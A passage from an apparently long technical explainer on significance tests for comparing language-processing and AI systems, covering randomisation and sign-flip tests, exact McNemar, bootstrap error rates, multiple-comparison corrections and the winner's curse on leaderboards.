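If the results are exchangeable within items, every arrangement that swapping can produce from them was equally likely to be the one observed. The p-value is at most 0.05 only if the observed arrangement is among the 5% with the largest gaps, so the probability of a p-value that low is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any metric and any distribution of scores, with 10 items or 10,000.

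The false-positive rate is often below this limit. With 30 disagreements, a 21–9 split gives p = 0.043 and a 20–10 split gives 0.099, and no split gives a value in between. A 0.05 threshold therefore produces a false positive 4.3% of the time. With very few disagreements, the test cannot reject at all. The most one-sided result on *m* disagreements has a two-sided p-value of 2/2^*m*, which is 0.125 for four disagreements, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. In the earlier 30-question example, where A alone was right on four questions, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the randomisation test gives p = 0.125. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) derives the same minimum, 2/256, for a comparison on eight separate parts of a data set.

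The ranking argument also requires that swapping can reach the same set of arrangements from every starting arrangement. Flipping an independent coin for each item to decide whether to swap it meets this requirement. Swapping exactly half the items every time, to mix the two systems evenly, violates it because the reachable arrangements then depend on the starting one. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn against a similar scheme for two separate groups because it produces too many false positives.

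### Listing every swap or sampling some

With *n* items there are 2^*n* patterns of swaps, which is about a million for 20 items and about 10⁶⁰ for 200. An *exact* test covers all of them. Yeh lists every pattern for up to 20 items, and Chandrahas's library does so for up to 12. For larger test sets, testers usually draw patterns at random, which is why the test is called approximate.

Sampling shuffles at random preserves the guarantee, provided that the tester counts the observed arrangement among them. Under the null hypothesis, the observed arrangement and the *R* random ones are then equally likely to hold any given place in a ranking of all *R* + 1. This is why the formula (*c* + 1) / (*R* + 1) adds one to both counts. If a tester draws only 20 shuffles and divides *c* by 20 instead, the result is significant at a threshold of 0.05 when *c* is 0 or 1, which happens with probability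 2/21, or 9.5%, if there are no ties. With the correct formula, only *c* = 0 is significant, and the probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. Thousands of shuffles make the error negligible at this threshold, but Hemerik and Goeman point out that it matters again when a tester lowers the threshold to account for many comparisons, because the uncorrected p-value can still be zero.

For many metrics, there is a faster way to compute the exact p-value. Many patterns of swaps produce the same lead, so an algorithm can track the probability of each possible lead instead of listing the patterns. It starts with a lead of 0, which has probability 1. For each question that only one system got right, it moves half of each lead's probability up by one and half down by one. After 30 such questions, the roughly one billion patterns give only 31 possible leads, and the p-value is the total probability of the leads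 at least as far from 0 as the observed one.

Zmigrod and colleagues use this idea for any score that adds up whole numbers over items, such as the number of words a program labels correctly in each sentence. They speed it up by combining items in pairs, then pairs of pairs, using the fast Fourier transform. They timed it on two simulated programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with accuracy and sentence lengths modelled on a real program. For 10,000 sentences, computing the exact p-value for the difference in accuracy took about a tenth of a second, 10 times faster than 20,000 random shuffles and 3 times faster than 5,000. Since 20,000 shuffles took only about a second, avoiding sampling error matters more than saving time. With 20,000 shuffles, that error would have been about 0.0015 for a p-value near 0.05.

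### F1, where swapping changes the totals

When the metric is accuracy, a swap moves one correct answer from one system to the other. With F1, it can also change the number of answers each system gave, which is the denominator of precision. Yeh introduced the test for this case.

The two-sample t-test, a standard test for proportions and the chi-squared test all treat the two programs' results as independent. Yeh measured positive correlations between programs, so these tests understate the significance of real differences. Paired tests such as the *sign test*, which is the same coin-flip calculation as the exact McNemar test, avoid this problem and can handle recall, but they cannot directly handle precision or F1.

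In Yeh's worked example, two methods look for grammatical modifiers in the same text, which contains 103. Both methods find 19 of these, method I alone finds another 28, and method II alone finds another 6. Both also report the same 5 modifiers that are not there, while method I alone reports another 43 and method II alone another 9. The test can leave the 24 shared responses in place. It assigns each of the other 86 (34 correct and 52 spurious) to one of the two methods by a coin toss.

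The table shows the real results and one possible shuffle from the coin flips, in which method I receives 20 of the 34 correct responses and 24 of the 52 spurious ones.

| | Correct | Spurious | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed, method I** | 47 | 48 | 49.5% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| **Observed, method II** | 25 | 14 | 64.1% | 24.3% | 35.2% |
| Shuffled, method I | 39 | 29 | 57.4% | 37.9% | 45.6% |
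| Shuffled, method II | 33 | 33 | 50.0% | 32.0% | 39.1% |

The shuffle cuts method I's responses from 95 to 68 and narrows the F1 gap from 12.3 points to 6.6. Yeh drew 1,048,576 shuffles. Method I's lead in F1 was at least as large as the observed one in 14,794 of them, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The p-value was 0.025 for method II's lead in precision and 0.00009 for method I's lead in recall. To check the random numbers, Yeh repeated the whole run and compared the recall p-value with that of the sign test, which is 0.0001 for a 28–6 split.

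In this example, too, an exact calculation is easy. The scores depend only on how many of the 34 correct responses and how many of the 52 spurious ones go to method I, so there are 35 × 53 = 1,855 combinations to consider, each with a known probability, instead of 2⁸⁶ patterns. *A Note on Approximate Randomization Test of F-measure* (Takamura, 2015) uses a related shortcut for programs that label each item yes or no. Two such programs can disagree in four ways, depending on the right answer and on which of them said yes. Each shuffle therefore needs only four random numbers, one for the number of swaps within each kind of disagreement, however many items there are. The paper's printed inequality for counting shuffles is the wrong way round. The count should include shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the real one.

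The problem is harder when an item is a whole sentence or document, because one swap moves several correct and several incorrect answers together. Zmigrod and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case by tracking four totals, the correct and incorrect answers of each system. The running time then grows with the fourth power of the number of items, instead of slightly faster than linearly, and they report no timings for it. Two totals would be enough, because swaps don't change the combined number of correct or incorrect answers, so one system's totals determine the other's. For F1 over sentences, random shuffles remain the usual choice.

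### Exchangeable labels and equal averages

A small p-value from this test is evidence against exchangeable labels, but readers usually want to know whether A's average score is higher than B's. For right-or-wrong answers on independently drawn questions, exchangeability is equivalent to equal accuracy, because both hold exactly when "only A is right" and "only B is right" are equally probable.

With other scores, they can differ. Suppose markers grade essays by two systems, and A scores 1 mark more than B on 90% of topics and 9 marks less on the other 10%. Their averages over all topics are then equal (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). A test set of ten randomly chosen topics has a 35% chance of containing none of the topics on which A scores lower. In that case, A leads by 1 mark on all ten, and only two of the 1,024 patterns of swaps give a gap that large, so p = 0.002.

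The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis here, since A usually has the higher mark and the labels therefore carry information. But a tester who concludes that A has the higher average is wrong, and about 35% of such test sets will lead to this mistake. The paired bootstrap fails on the same data, because every resample also shows a lead of exactly 1 mark. The problem shrinks as the test set grows. With 1,000 topics, A would fail badly on about 100. Swapping keeps the size of each item's difference, so the shuffled averages would vary about as much as real ones do.

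For an average score, a swap only changes the sign of an item's difference, so many authors call the method a *sign-flip test*. The guarantee then requires only that the differences be symmetric around zero, meaning a lead of any size is as probable for B as for A. The essay marks break this condition. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for judging small improvements, uses the test for the hypothesis that the true difference is zero and states the symmetry condition. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) wrongly treats symmetry as a consequence of a zero average. That study compared results on 20 or fewer tasks in some analyses and 36 in others, so asymmetric differences could affect its results.

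F1 raises a similar difficulty. A cautious system that reports little and a liberal one that reports a lot can have the same F1 even though their labels are easy to tell apart. Each shuffle turns them into two moderate systems, whose F1 gap may vary less than that of the original pair. The p-value is therefore exact for testing whether the labels are exchangeable, but only approximate for testing whether the F1 scores are equal.

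The mismatch is worse when two systems answer different questions and the tester shuffles labels across the two groups. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that if the groups differ in both size and variance, such a test can reject the hypothesis of equal averages too often, even in very large samples. The tester may even conclude that the worse system is better. Pairing avoids this fault because both systems have a result on every item.

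### From Fisher's tea cups to message understanding

The statistician Ronald Fisher set out the idea in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). In the book's best-known experiment, a woman tastes eight cups of tea to find the four into which the milk went first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who cannot taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of choosing correctly. Fisher also applied sign flips to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, where each pair had one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. He had no computer to go through the 32,768 possible patterns of signs. *Multiple testing* (2026) repeats the calculation with the first six pairs. For these, 44 of the 64 patterns give a total difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.69.

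E. J. G. Pitman developed the theory in papers published in 1937 and 1938 on tests that apply to samples from any population, and Meyer Dwass proposed random sampling of the permutations in 1957. Eric Noreen's 1989 textbook on computer-intensive tests introduced researchers in other fields to the method and the term "approximate randomisation".

In Fisher's tea experiment, the experimenter put the cups in random order, so the 1 in 70 probability follows from the design and needs no assumption about the taster. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, reserve the name "randomisation test" for experiments of this kind and use "permutation test" where the justification is random sampling from populations. In a machine-learning comparison, by contrast, both systems answer every question and nobody assigns them at random, so exchangeability is an assumption about how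 the results arose, whichever name the tester uses.

Language-processing researchers adopted the method through the Message Understanding Conferences, which evaluated programs that extracted facts from text. At the third, in May 1991, 15 systems read 100 news messages about terrorism in Latin America and filled in forms recording who had done what to whom. Chinchor, Hirschman and Lewis (1993), in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems*, chose approximate randomisation because they did not know how the scores were distributed. For each message, they tossed a simulated coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' counts, then recomputed recall and precision from the new totals. They repeated this 9,999 times for each pair of systems.

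They explain the test with two imaginary comparisons. In the first, two systems have identical results on 49 of 50 relevant messages. On the remaining message, one system scores 15 out of 20 and the other scores 0, which gives them overall precisions of 75% and 73.5%. Whichever way the coins fall, one system ends up with the zero, so the gap is always 1.5 points and the p-value is 1. In the second comparison, one system scores 15 out of 20 on every message and the other scores 18 out of 20. Almost every shuffle shrinks that gap, so the p-value is close to zero.

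Among the 105 pairs of real systems, 62 differed significantly in both recall and precision at a threshold of 0.10, 41 in only one of them and 2 in neither. At the stricter threshold of 0.01, 33 pairs differed in both. The same numerical gap could be significant for one pair and not for another, so Chinchor and colleagues could not give a fixed number of points that separates real gaps from chance ones. They also noted that the test does not show whether the 100 messages were representative.

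The method remained standard at the conferences. For the sixth, in 1995, Chinchor's *Statistical Significance of MUC-6 Results* used 10,000 shuffles and a threshold of 0.01. For each system, it listed the others whose F1 scores were not significantly different. Many of these groups overlapped, and Chinchor warned against reading the scores as a ranking. But Chinchor also described the systems in a group as equivalent and their differences as due to chance, which a nonsignificant result cannot establish, especially at such a strict threshold.

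## How often the two tests err, and how they compare

The Message Understanding Conferences used the randomisation test, while many machine translation researchers followed Koehn in using the bootstrap. In 2005 Riezler and Maxwell ran both tests on the same systems to see whether either finds a significant difference too easily.

### Translation systems built to be equal

To look for false positives, Riezler and Maxwell needed equally good systems. They trained six variants of a program that chooses among 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence by weighing features, such as the phrases a candidate contains. Variants 2 to 6 could draw on slightly more features than variant 1, but the extra features were redundant, and training selected the same number each time. The variants therefore used much the same information but produced slightly different translations.

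The test set was 2,000 short sentences. The metric was NIST, which resembles BLEU but gives more weight to rare word sequences. These systems score around 6.5, and Variant 1 differed from the others by about 0.03.

| Variant 1 compared with | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation test, p-value | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.028 |
| Bootstrap, p-value | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

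Riezler and Maxwell used a stricter threshold than usual, 0.015, because they were making five comparisons. Only three p-values fell below it, all from the bootstrap. They counted these as false positives and recommended the randomisation test, which also doesn't assume a representative sample.

The count of three against none depends on the threshold. At 0.05 the bootstrap rejects in all five comparisons and the randomisation test in four, and at 0.01 neither test rejects in any. Four rejections out of five is far more than the 5% expected if the variants were equal, so either they were not quite equal, or variant 1, which appears in every comparison, had an unusual result on these sentences. Five overlapping comparisons on one test set cannot measure an error rate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any two real systems probably differ a little, so real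 data rarely satisfy the null hypothesis, and an experimenter who needs it to be true has to simulate data.

### One tail against two

The comparison was also uneven. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014) noticed in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* that the published bootstrap takes absolute values before subtracting the mean, the fault described earlier, and so counts only one tail, whereas the randomisation test counted both. Doubling the bootstrap p-values gives 0.028, 0.026, 0.056, 0.078 and 0.026, which are within 0.006 of the randomisation values and slightly above them in two of the five cases. Graham and colleagues left open whether the fault was in the experiment or only in the printed pseudocode, but the close match after doubling suggests that it was in the experiment.

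Their study used human judgement as the standard. They paid online workers to rate the output of the systems entered in the WMT workshop's 2012 translation task, 12 translating from Spanish to English and 11 from English to Spanish. They collected 82,100 ratings of adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and 62,400 of fluency. After they removed control items and the work of unreliable raters, each system had roughly 1,000 to 1,500 ratings of each kind. For every pair of systems, they tested whether the human ratings differed significantly, using fluency only where adequacy gave no clear winner. They then ran three one-sided tests (Koehn's win count, the shifted bootstrap and the randomisation test) on four automatic metrics.

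With BLEU and a threshold of 0.05, each of the three tests agreed with the human verdict on 53 of the 66 Spanish-to-English pairs (80.3%) and 34 of the 55 English-to-Spanish pairs (61.8%). The tests gave the same verdicts with BLEU at every threshold, and with the other three metrics their totals never differed by more than two pairs.

This is good evidence that the tests are interchangeable on data of this kind, but it doesn't measure their false positive rates. When a test disagrees with the human verdict, the test may have erred, BLEU may be a poor measure of translation quality, or there may have been too few ratings to detect a real difference, and the design gives no way to tell which. The low English-to-Spanish figure probably reflects the metrics, since Graham and colleagues note that no significance test can repair a flawed metric. The comparison also doesn't need representative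 sentences, because it only checks whether people and metrics reached the same verdicts on the same systems' translations.

### Search engines and agreement between tests

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have larger collections of past results. Their items are *topics*, which are search requests with a list of the documents that assessors judged relevant. Smucker and colleagues compared every pair of systems entered in the same round of TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. Five rounds gave 18,820 pairs, each with results on 50 topics. The metric was mean average precision, which is high when relevant documents come near the top of a system's results.

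In one pair, system A scored 0.258 and system B scored 0.206. The two-sided p-value was 0.0138 from the randomisation test, 0.0107 from the bootstrap and 0.0153 from the paired t-test. The sign test gave 0.32, because A was ahead on only 29 of the 50 topics and the sign test does not account for the size of each lead. The bootstrap and the randomisation test led to the same conclusion, but the sign test led to a different one because it tests a different quantity from the reported difference in scores.

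Smucker and colleagues excluded pairs for which every test gave a p-value below 0.0001. On the remaining 11,986 pairs, the bootstrap and randomisation p-values had a root mean square difference of 0.011. Among small p-values, the bootstrap's were slightly but consistently lower, and adding 0.005 to all the bootstrap p-values improved the match.

Agreement between tests does not show which one is right. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) gives a counterexample: a test that always returned one minus the permutation p-value would constantly disagree with the permutation test and still have the correct false positive rate. The TREC study, like the comparison by Graham and colleagues, needs no assumption about where the topics came from because it makes no claim about the truth.

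### Simulated topics with a known answer

Urbano and colleagues simulated data so that they knew whether the null hypothesis was true. They picked two real TREC systems at random and fitted a statistical model of how each system's scores are distributed and how strongly the two systems' scores tend to rise and fall together. To make the null hypothesis true, they gave both systems the same score distribution but kept the link between their scores. They then drew new topics from the model, ran the tests and counted the significant results, all of which were false positives. They repeated this about 1.7 million times for each of five metrics and three topic-set sizes. They measured power with a second set of simulations in which the systems really differed. The two sets produced more than 500 million p-values.

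With 50 topics, the t-test and the randomisation test made false positives at almost exactly the stated rate. The bootstrap made more.

| Threshold, with 50 topics | Randomisation test and t-test | Bootstrap | Bootstrap rate expected from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, two-sided | 5% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 5%, one-sided | 5% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 1%, two-sided | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The last column comes from a short calculation that explains the excess, which has two causes. First, the averages of resampled test sets vary too little, by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*) for *n* items, because the item differences spread less around their own average than around the true one. Second, the shifted bootstrap compares the gap with a nearly normal curve. If the item differences are roughly normal, the gap divided by its estimated standard error follows a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. With 50 items,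 the bootstrap therefore rejects at 1.94 estimated standard errors, while the t-test requires 2.01. The gap between two equally good systems exceeds 1.94 estimated standard errors about 5.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 6.7% for 25 items and 5.2% for 200, so the excess is small on a test set as large as the running example.

The bootstrap also detected real differences slightly more often than the other tests, especially on small topic sets. Urbano and colleagues do not consider this an advantage, because a test that rejects more readily finds more false differences as well as more real ones. With 100 topics, the bootstrap, randomisation and t-tests had nearly the same power. They recommend using the t-test for averages and the randomisation test for other scores, and no longer using the shifted bootstrap.

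They also counted significant results in which the worse system scored higher. With 50 topics and a true gap of 0.01 in average precision, about 9.5% of comparisons were significant in the t-test, and the worse system scored higher in about 7% of those. Koehn's comparison of the Portuguese and Danish systems showed the same pattern.

The simulation draws its new topics at random from the model, so it measures only how often the tests err when the test set is representative. It also gives both systems the same distribution of scores, which makes their results exchangeable or nearly exchangeable, and exchangeability is the randomisation test's null hypothesis. The simulation therefore doesn't cover systems with equal averages but differently shaped score distributions, like the two essay writers earlier.

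Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, simulated a different situation, using test sets of 1,000 items with five human ratings and five responses from each system per item. Because they knew the underlying distributions, they could draw many new test sets to compute what they call the true p-value, then check how close a bootstrap on one test set came to it. This true value depends on the two systems and the size of the test set, whereas an ordinary p-value is computed from one set of results.

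Resampling items and keeping all five responses to each gave an estimate that was off by 0.006 for two identical systems and by 0.002 for two slightly different ones. Using only the first response to each item gave errors of 0.042 and 0.063, large enough to turn a clearly nonsignificant result into a significant one. Each figure is for the best-performing of six or more metrics, so the error with a metric chosen in advance would usually be larger. Here too the items are random draws from a known population. The study covers only versions of the bootstrap, so it doesn't show how the bootstrap compares with the randomisation test.

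### When the systems rarely disagree

For right-or-wrong scores, the number of questions on which the two results disagree matters more than the total number of questions. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of software agents that search email, compared results on the same questions in 114 settings. The median setting had 18 disagreements, and 20 settings had fewer than ten. The study used the exact McNemar test there because a bootstrap over all the questions treats a few disagreements in one direction as a stable average.

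If two equally good systems disagree on exactly eight of 200 questions, the bootstrap's 95% percentile interval excludes zero when the disagreements split 8–0 or 7–1 in either direction, which happens 7.0% of the time. The exact permutation test rejects only when they split 8–0, which happens 0.8% of the time. With four disagreements, the bootstrap errs 12.5% of the time and the exact test never rejects. In both cases, the bootstrap errs more often than its stated 5% and the exact test errs less often.

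*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison using the small model Gemma in which the bootstrap interval excluded zero but the exact McNemar p-value was 0.0625. The p-value had this value because there were five disagreements, all in the same direction. The study had specified the McNemar test for its formal decisions, so it did not claim an improvement.

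With more disagreements, the exact test's conservatism slightly reduces its power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated pairs of systems whose true gap should give 80% power under the usual formula. The paired bootstrap, the uncorrected McNemar test and its mid-p version all had median power of 79%. The exact test and the continuity-corrected version fell about 3 points short. For graded scores, where no simple formula may be available, the study recommends the paired bootstrap.

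### Comparing more than two systems

So far each test has made a single comparison. Leaderboards and system papers usually contain many. If each of *k* independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*. Riezler and Maxwell work it out for 15 systems, the number at the Third Message Understanding Conference. The formula gives 99.5% for the 105 pairs, so somebody who tests every pair of equal systems is almost certain to find a "significant" difference.

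Tests on the same questions are not independent, which somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The formula for independent tests gives a 26% chance across the six pairs, but the simulated rate was 19%, because pairs that share a model tend to give similar results. That is still almost four times the intended 5%.

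The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so with six tests at 0.05/6 the family-wise rate cannot exceed 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another. In the simulation, the rate was 4.2%.

The *Holm correction* gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The tester sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the first is significant. The Holm thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

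Both corrections need only p-values, so they work with the bootstrap and the randomisation test, but they require more shuffles. With 105 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00048, so no result can be significant with fewer than 2,099 shuffles, and estimating a p-value precisely takes many more.

Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a *repeated-measures analysis of variance*, a single test of whether all the models are equal. It compares the spread among the models' averages with the noise that remains after allowing for each question's difficulty. The tester compares pairs of models only if this first test is significant, and still applies a correction. In the simulation, the first test had a false positive rate of 5.2%.

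The corrections changed the conclusions on real data. Six open models with about 7 billion parameters answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three still did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. One of those three was not significant under a slightly different but equally defensible model of the data, where its p-value was 0.0034 and the cut-off was 0.0033.

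### Choosing the metric or the version afterwards

Making several comparisons and reporting only a significant one can raise the chance of a false positive. Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014), in *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, simulated a choice between two independent metrics. If each has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, a researcher who reports whichever is significant has a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) of reporting a false difference. The increase is smaller when the metrics agree closely, and there is none when they are identical. Correcting for the number of metrics tried works only if the researcher discloses that number.

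The choice of metric can matter even when a difference is not due to chance. In another of Riezler and Maxwell's experiments, a new translation system beat its baseline on NIST, 6.58 to 6.43, with a p-value below 0.0001. It scored slightly lower than the baseline on BLEU and on an F-score, but not significantly. They concluded that NIST is better at detecting small improvements. It is equally plausible that the new system had improved at what NIST rewards, and the p-value can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

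Søgaard and colleagues proposed replacing the usual threshold of 0.05 with 0.0025. Among the 30 disagreements in the running example, a 21–9 split (a 6-point lead for A) is significant at 0.05, but 0.0025 requires a 24–6 split (a 9-point lead). Wein and colleagues object that Søgaard and colleagues could not have known the correct p-values and aimed at a nonstandard kind of guarantee. Another drawback of a stricter fixed threshold is that it makes the same allowance for a researcher who tried one metric as for one who tried twenty.

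A similar problem arises when a developer tests several versions of a system privately and publishes the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tried 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on one platform before a release. Outsiders seldom know the number of variants, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be without undermining a published lead.

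The lead required depends on how alike the variants are, because near-copies add few extra chances of a lucky high score. A one-sided test at 5% requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors for a single version and 1.95 for the best of two independent versions. In the running example A leads by 1.84 standard errors, so it passes the one-sided test only if A was the sole version tried. Under the range of correlations that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones and require a lead of between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors.

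Hidden variants mattered for very few of the published claims checked, because most of the claims already lacked statistical support. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims tested there that one model is better than the model ranked just below it, 391 had no statistical support, even without any allowance for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

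### The winner's curse

Choosing the highest scorer also biases its score upward, since a model can come first partly or wholly because the questions happened to suit it. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. If A and B were equally good and had a paired standard error of 2.7 points, the higher of their two scores would on average exceed its true value by about 1.1 points. The bias grows with the number of close competitors.

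Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias with a modified bootstrap. They draw a resample of tasks, rank all the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on the resample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess over thousands of resamples estimates how much luck adds to the winning score.

The ordinary bootstrap works poorly when the top models are nearly equal. It treats the observed leader as truly ahead by the observed margin, though the margin may be luck, and so it underestimates how often other models would win. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, for example 268 out of 500. The extra noise in these smaller resamples outweighs the small observed margins, so the models have nearly equal chances of winning. Smaller resamples also exaggerate the effect of luck, so the method multiplies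 the result by √(*m*/*N*), where *m* is the number of tasks drawn and *N* the number in the benchmark.

A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, had results for 173 systems. Two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest were on benchmarks with 50 tasks.

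Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark and scoring it on the other half. The winner's score on the first half was too high by 2.4 points on average before the correction and off by 0.7 after it. The method treats the tasks as independent draws from a target population, so it corrects for chance in which tasks were drawn but not for bias in how the benchmark's creators chose them.

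Developers can also cause the winner's curse by using the test set to choose a prompt, the instructions given to a model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. The developer first fixes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. The estimate is the average over the splits, and a form of bootstrap gives its confidence interval.

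Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two automatic prompt-search methods. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, which is nearly equal across prompts. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 35% and 25% get weights of about 52% and 48%. Some of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore the real advantage of using the best prompt instead of a near-average of all of them.

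A simpler method in the same experiments gives a better idea of how much of the gain is luck. It picked the best prompt on half the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten such splits. Its scores were also above the reference, but they were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the scores from reused questions in all four combinations of subject and search method. Some of that gap may arise because half the questions identify the best prompt less reliably than the full set. The rest is inflation from choosing and testing the prompt on the same questions.

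## Where the representative-sample assumption enters

The simulated error rates and the corrections for luck all treat the test items as random draws from the population of interest, which real test items seldom are. Riezler and Maxwell argue that only the bootstrap depends on this assumption. In their account, the approximate randomisation test can test whether two sets of results are related even if the test set represents nothing larger. The bootstrap assumes that the test set is a good proxy for the population, and so allows claims about that population, which the randomisation test formally does not. Riezler and Maxwell recommend giving up such claims to get a more accurate test.

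Riezler and Maxwell are right about what the two methods assume, but switching tests does not remove the need for a representative sample. They compared versions of a translation program on 2,000 sentences of 5 to 15 words to learn how to improve such programs. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version expects it to do better on other sentences too, including longer ones. That expectation is a claim about a wider population of sentences, so it depends on how the 2,000 were chosen, whichever test produced the p-value.

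### What the test adds when the questions are fixed

Smucker and colleagues state the randomisation test's null hypothesis for a fixed set of items. Under this hypothesis, a single system produced both results on every item, and the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary.

If each system always gives the same answer to the same question, no test is needed to reject this hypothesis. A and B had different results on 30 of the 200 questions, and a single system of this kind cannot be both right and wrong on the same question. The p-value of 0.099 then measures only how lopsided the 20–10 split is compared with a series of coin tosses. It adds nothing to a claim about the fixed benchmark, which the tester can already check by counting.

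The test is more useful when answers vary from run to run. Suppose A gets question *i* right with probability *aᵢ* and B with probability *bᵢ*. A fixed-benchmark claim is now about these probabilities, and one run gives only a noisy estimate of them. If *aᵢ* = *bᵢ* on every question and the systems answer independently, the two results on each question are exchangeable, so the p-value is valid wherever the questions came from, and Riezler and Maxwell's argument holds in full. A small p-value is evidence that the two systems differ on at least one of the 200 questions.

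A tester usually wants to know something slightly different, namely whether A's average probability over the 200 questions is higher than B's. For that purpose the test is too cautious. Let *dᵢ* be A's result minus B's on question *i*, so that it is +1, 0 or −1. Shuffling keeps the size of *dᵢ* and randomises its sign, which gives it a variance of *dᵢ*². The average value of *dᵢ*² over many runs is

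E(*dᵢ*²) = var(*dᵢ*) + (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²

Only var(*dᵢ*) is noise in a fixed-benchmark comparison. The other term reflects a stable difference between the systems on that question, but shuffling counts it as noise too. In the extreme case where neither system ever changes its answers, the gap doesn't vary between runs, but the shuffled leads have a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 questions. The paired bootstrap has the same excess variance, because it redraws questions that a fixed-benchmark claim holds constant.

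### When the questions are a random draw

Now suppose that the 200 questions are a random draw from everything users will ask. Let *q*_A be the share of all those questions that only A gets right and *q*_B the share that only B gets right. When the draw produces a question on which the systems disagree, it favours A with probability

*q*_A / (*q*_A + *q*_B)

If the systems are equally accurate on the whole population, *q*_A equals *q*_B and this probability is one half. Each disagreement is then like a fair coin toss, as the exact McNemar test assumes. The p-value of 0.099 is therefore also a p-value for the hypothesis that A and B are equally accurate on everything users will ask.

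The randomisation test supports a population claim on the same condition as the bootstrap. For right-or-wrong answers, the algorithm and the p-value are the same for a fixed-benchmark claim and a population claim, but the population claim also depends on how the questions were chosen. This explains how the two tests could agree so closely in the TREC comparison by Smucker and colleagues, despite their different null hypotheses. For other kinds of scores, the randomisation test also needs the symmetry condition from the essay-marking example, which drawing questions at random does not guarantee.

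### Random assignment and random sampling

Chance can enter a study in two ways, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. In *random sampling*, chance decides which members of a population the researcher observes. Hemerik and Goeman take an example from Fisher, who imagined measuring the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Permuting the 200 heights between the two groups tests whether the two populations have the same distribution of heights, because the men are random samples from those populations.

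In *random assignment*, chance decides which treatment each subject receives. A clinical trial may recruit whichever volunteers come forward and then toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. The trial's conclusion is about the drug's effect on those volunteers. The coin toss matters because researchers can observe each volunteer's outcome with the drug or without it, but not both. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, define a randomisation test as one that holds both possible outcomes fixed for every subject and relies only on the randomness that people introduced.

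In a benchmark comparison, both systems answer every question, so random assignment isn't needed to make up for missing outcomes. Zhang and Zhao propose the name "quasi-randomization test" for any test without physical randomisation, and this definition covers the approximate randomisation test of two systems.

They chose a new name because two identical calculations can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose researchers pair patients and toss a coin in each pair to decide who gets which treatment. Swapping the labels within pairs then reproduces the assignments that the coin tosses could have produced. If the researchers instead paired patients who had already been treated, the calculation would be the same, but it would rest on the assumption that paired patients don't differ in any other relevant way.

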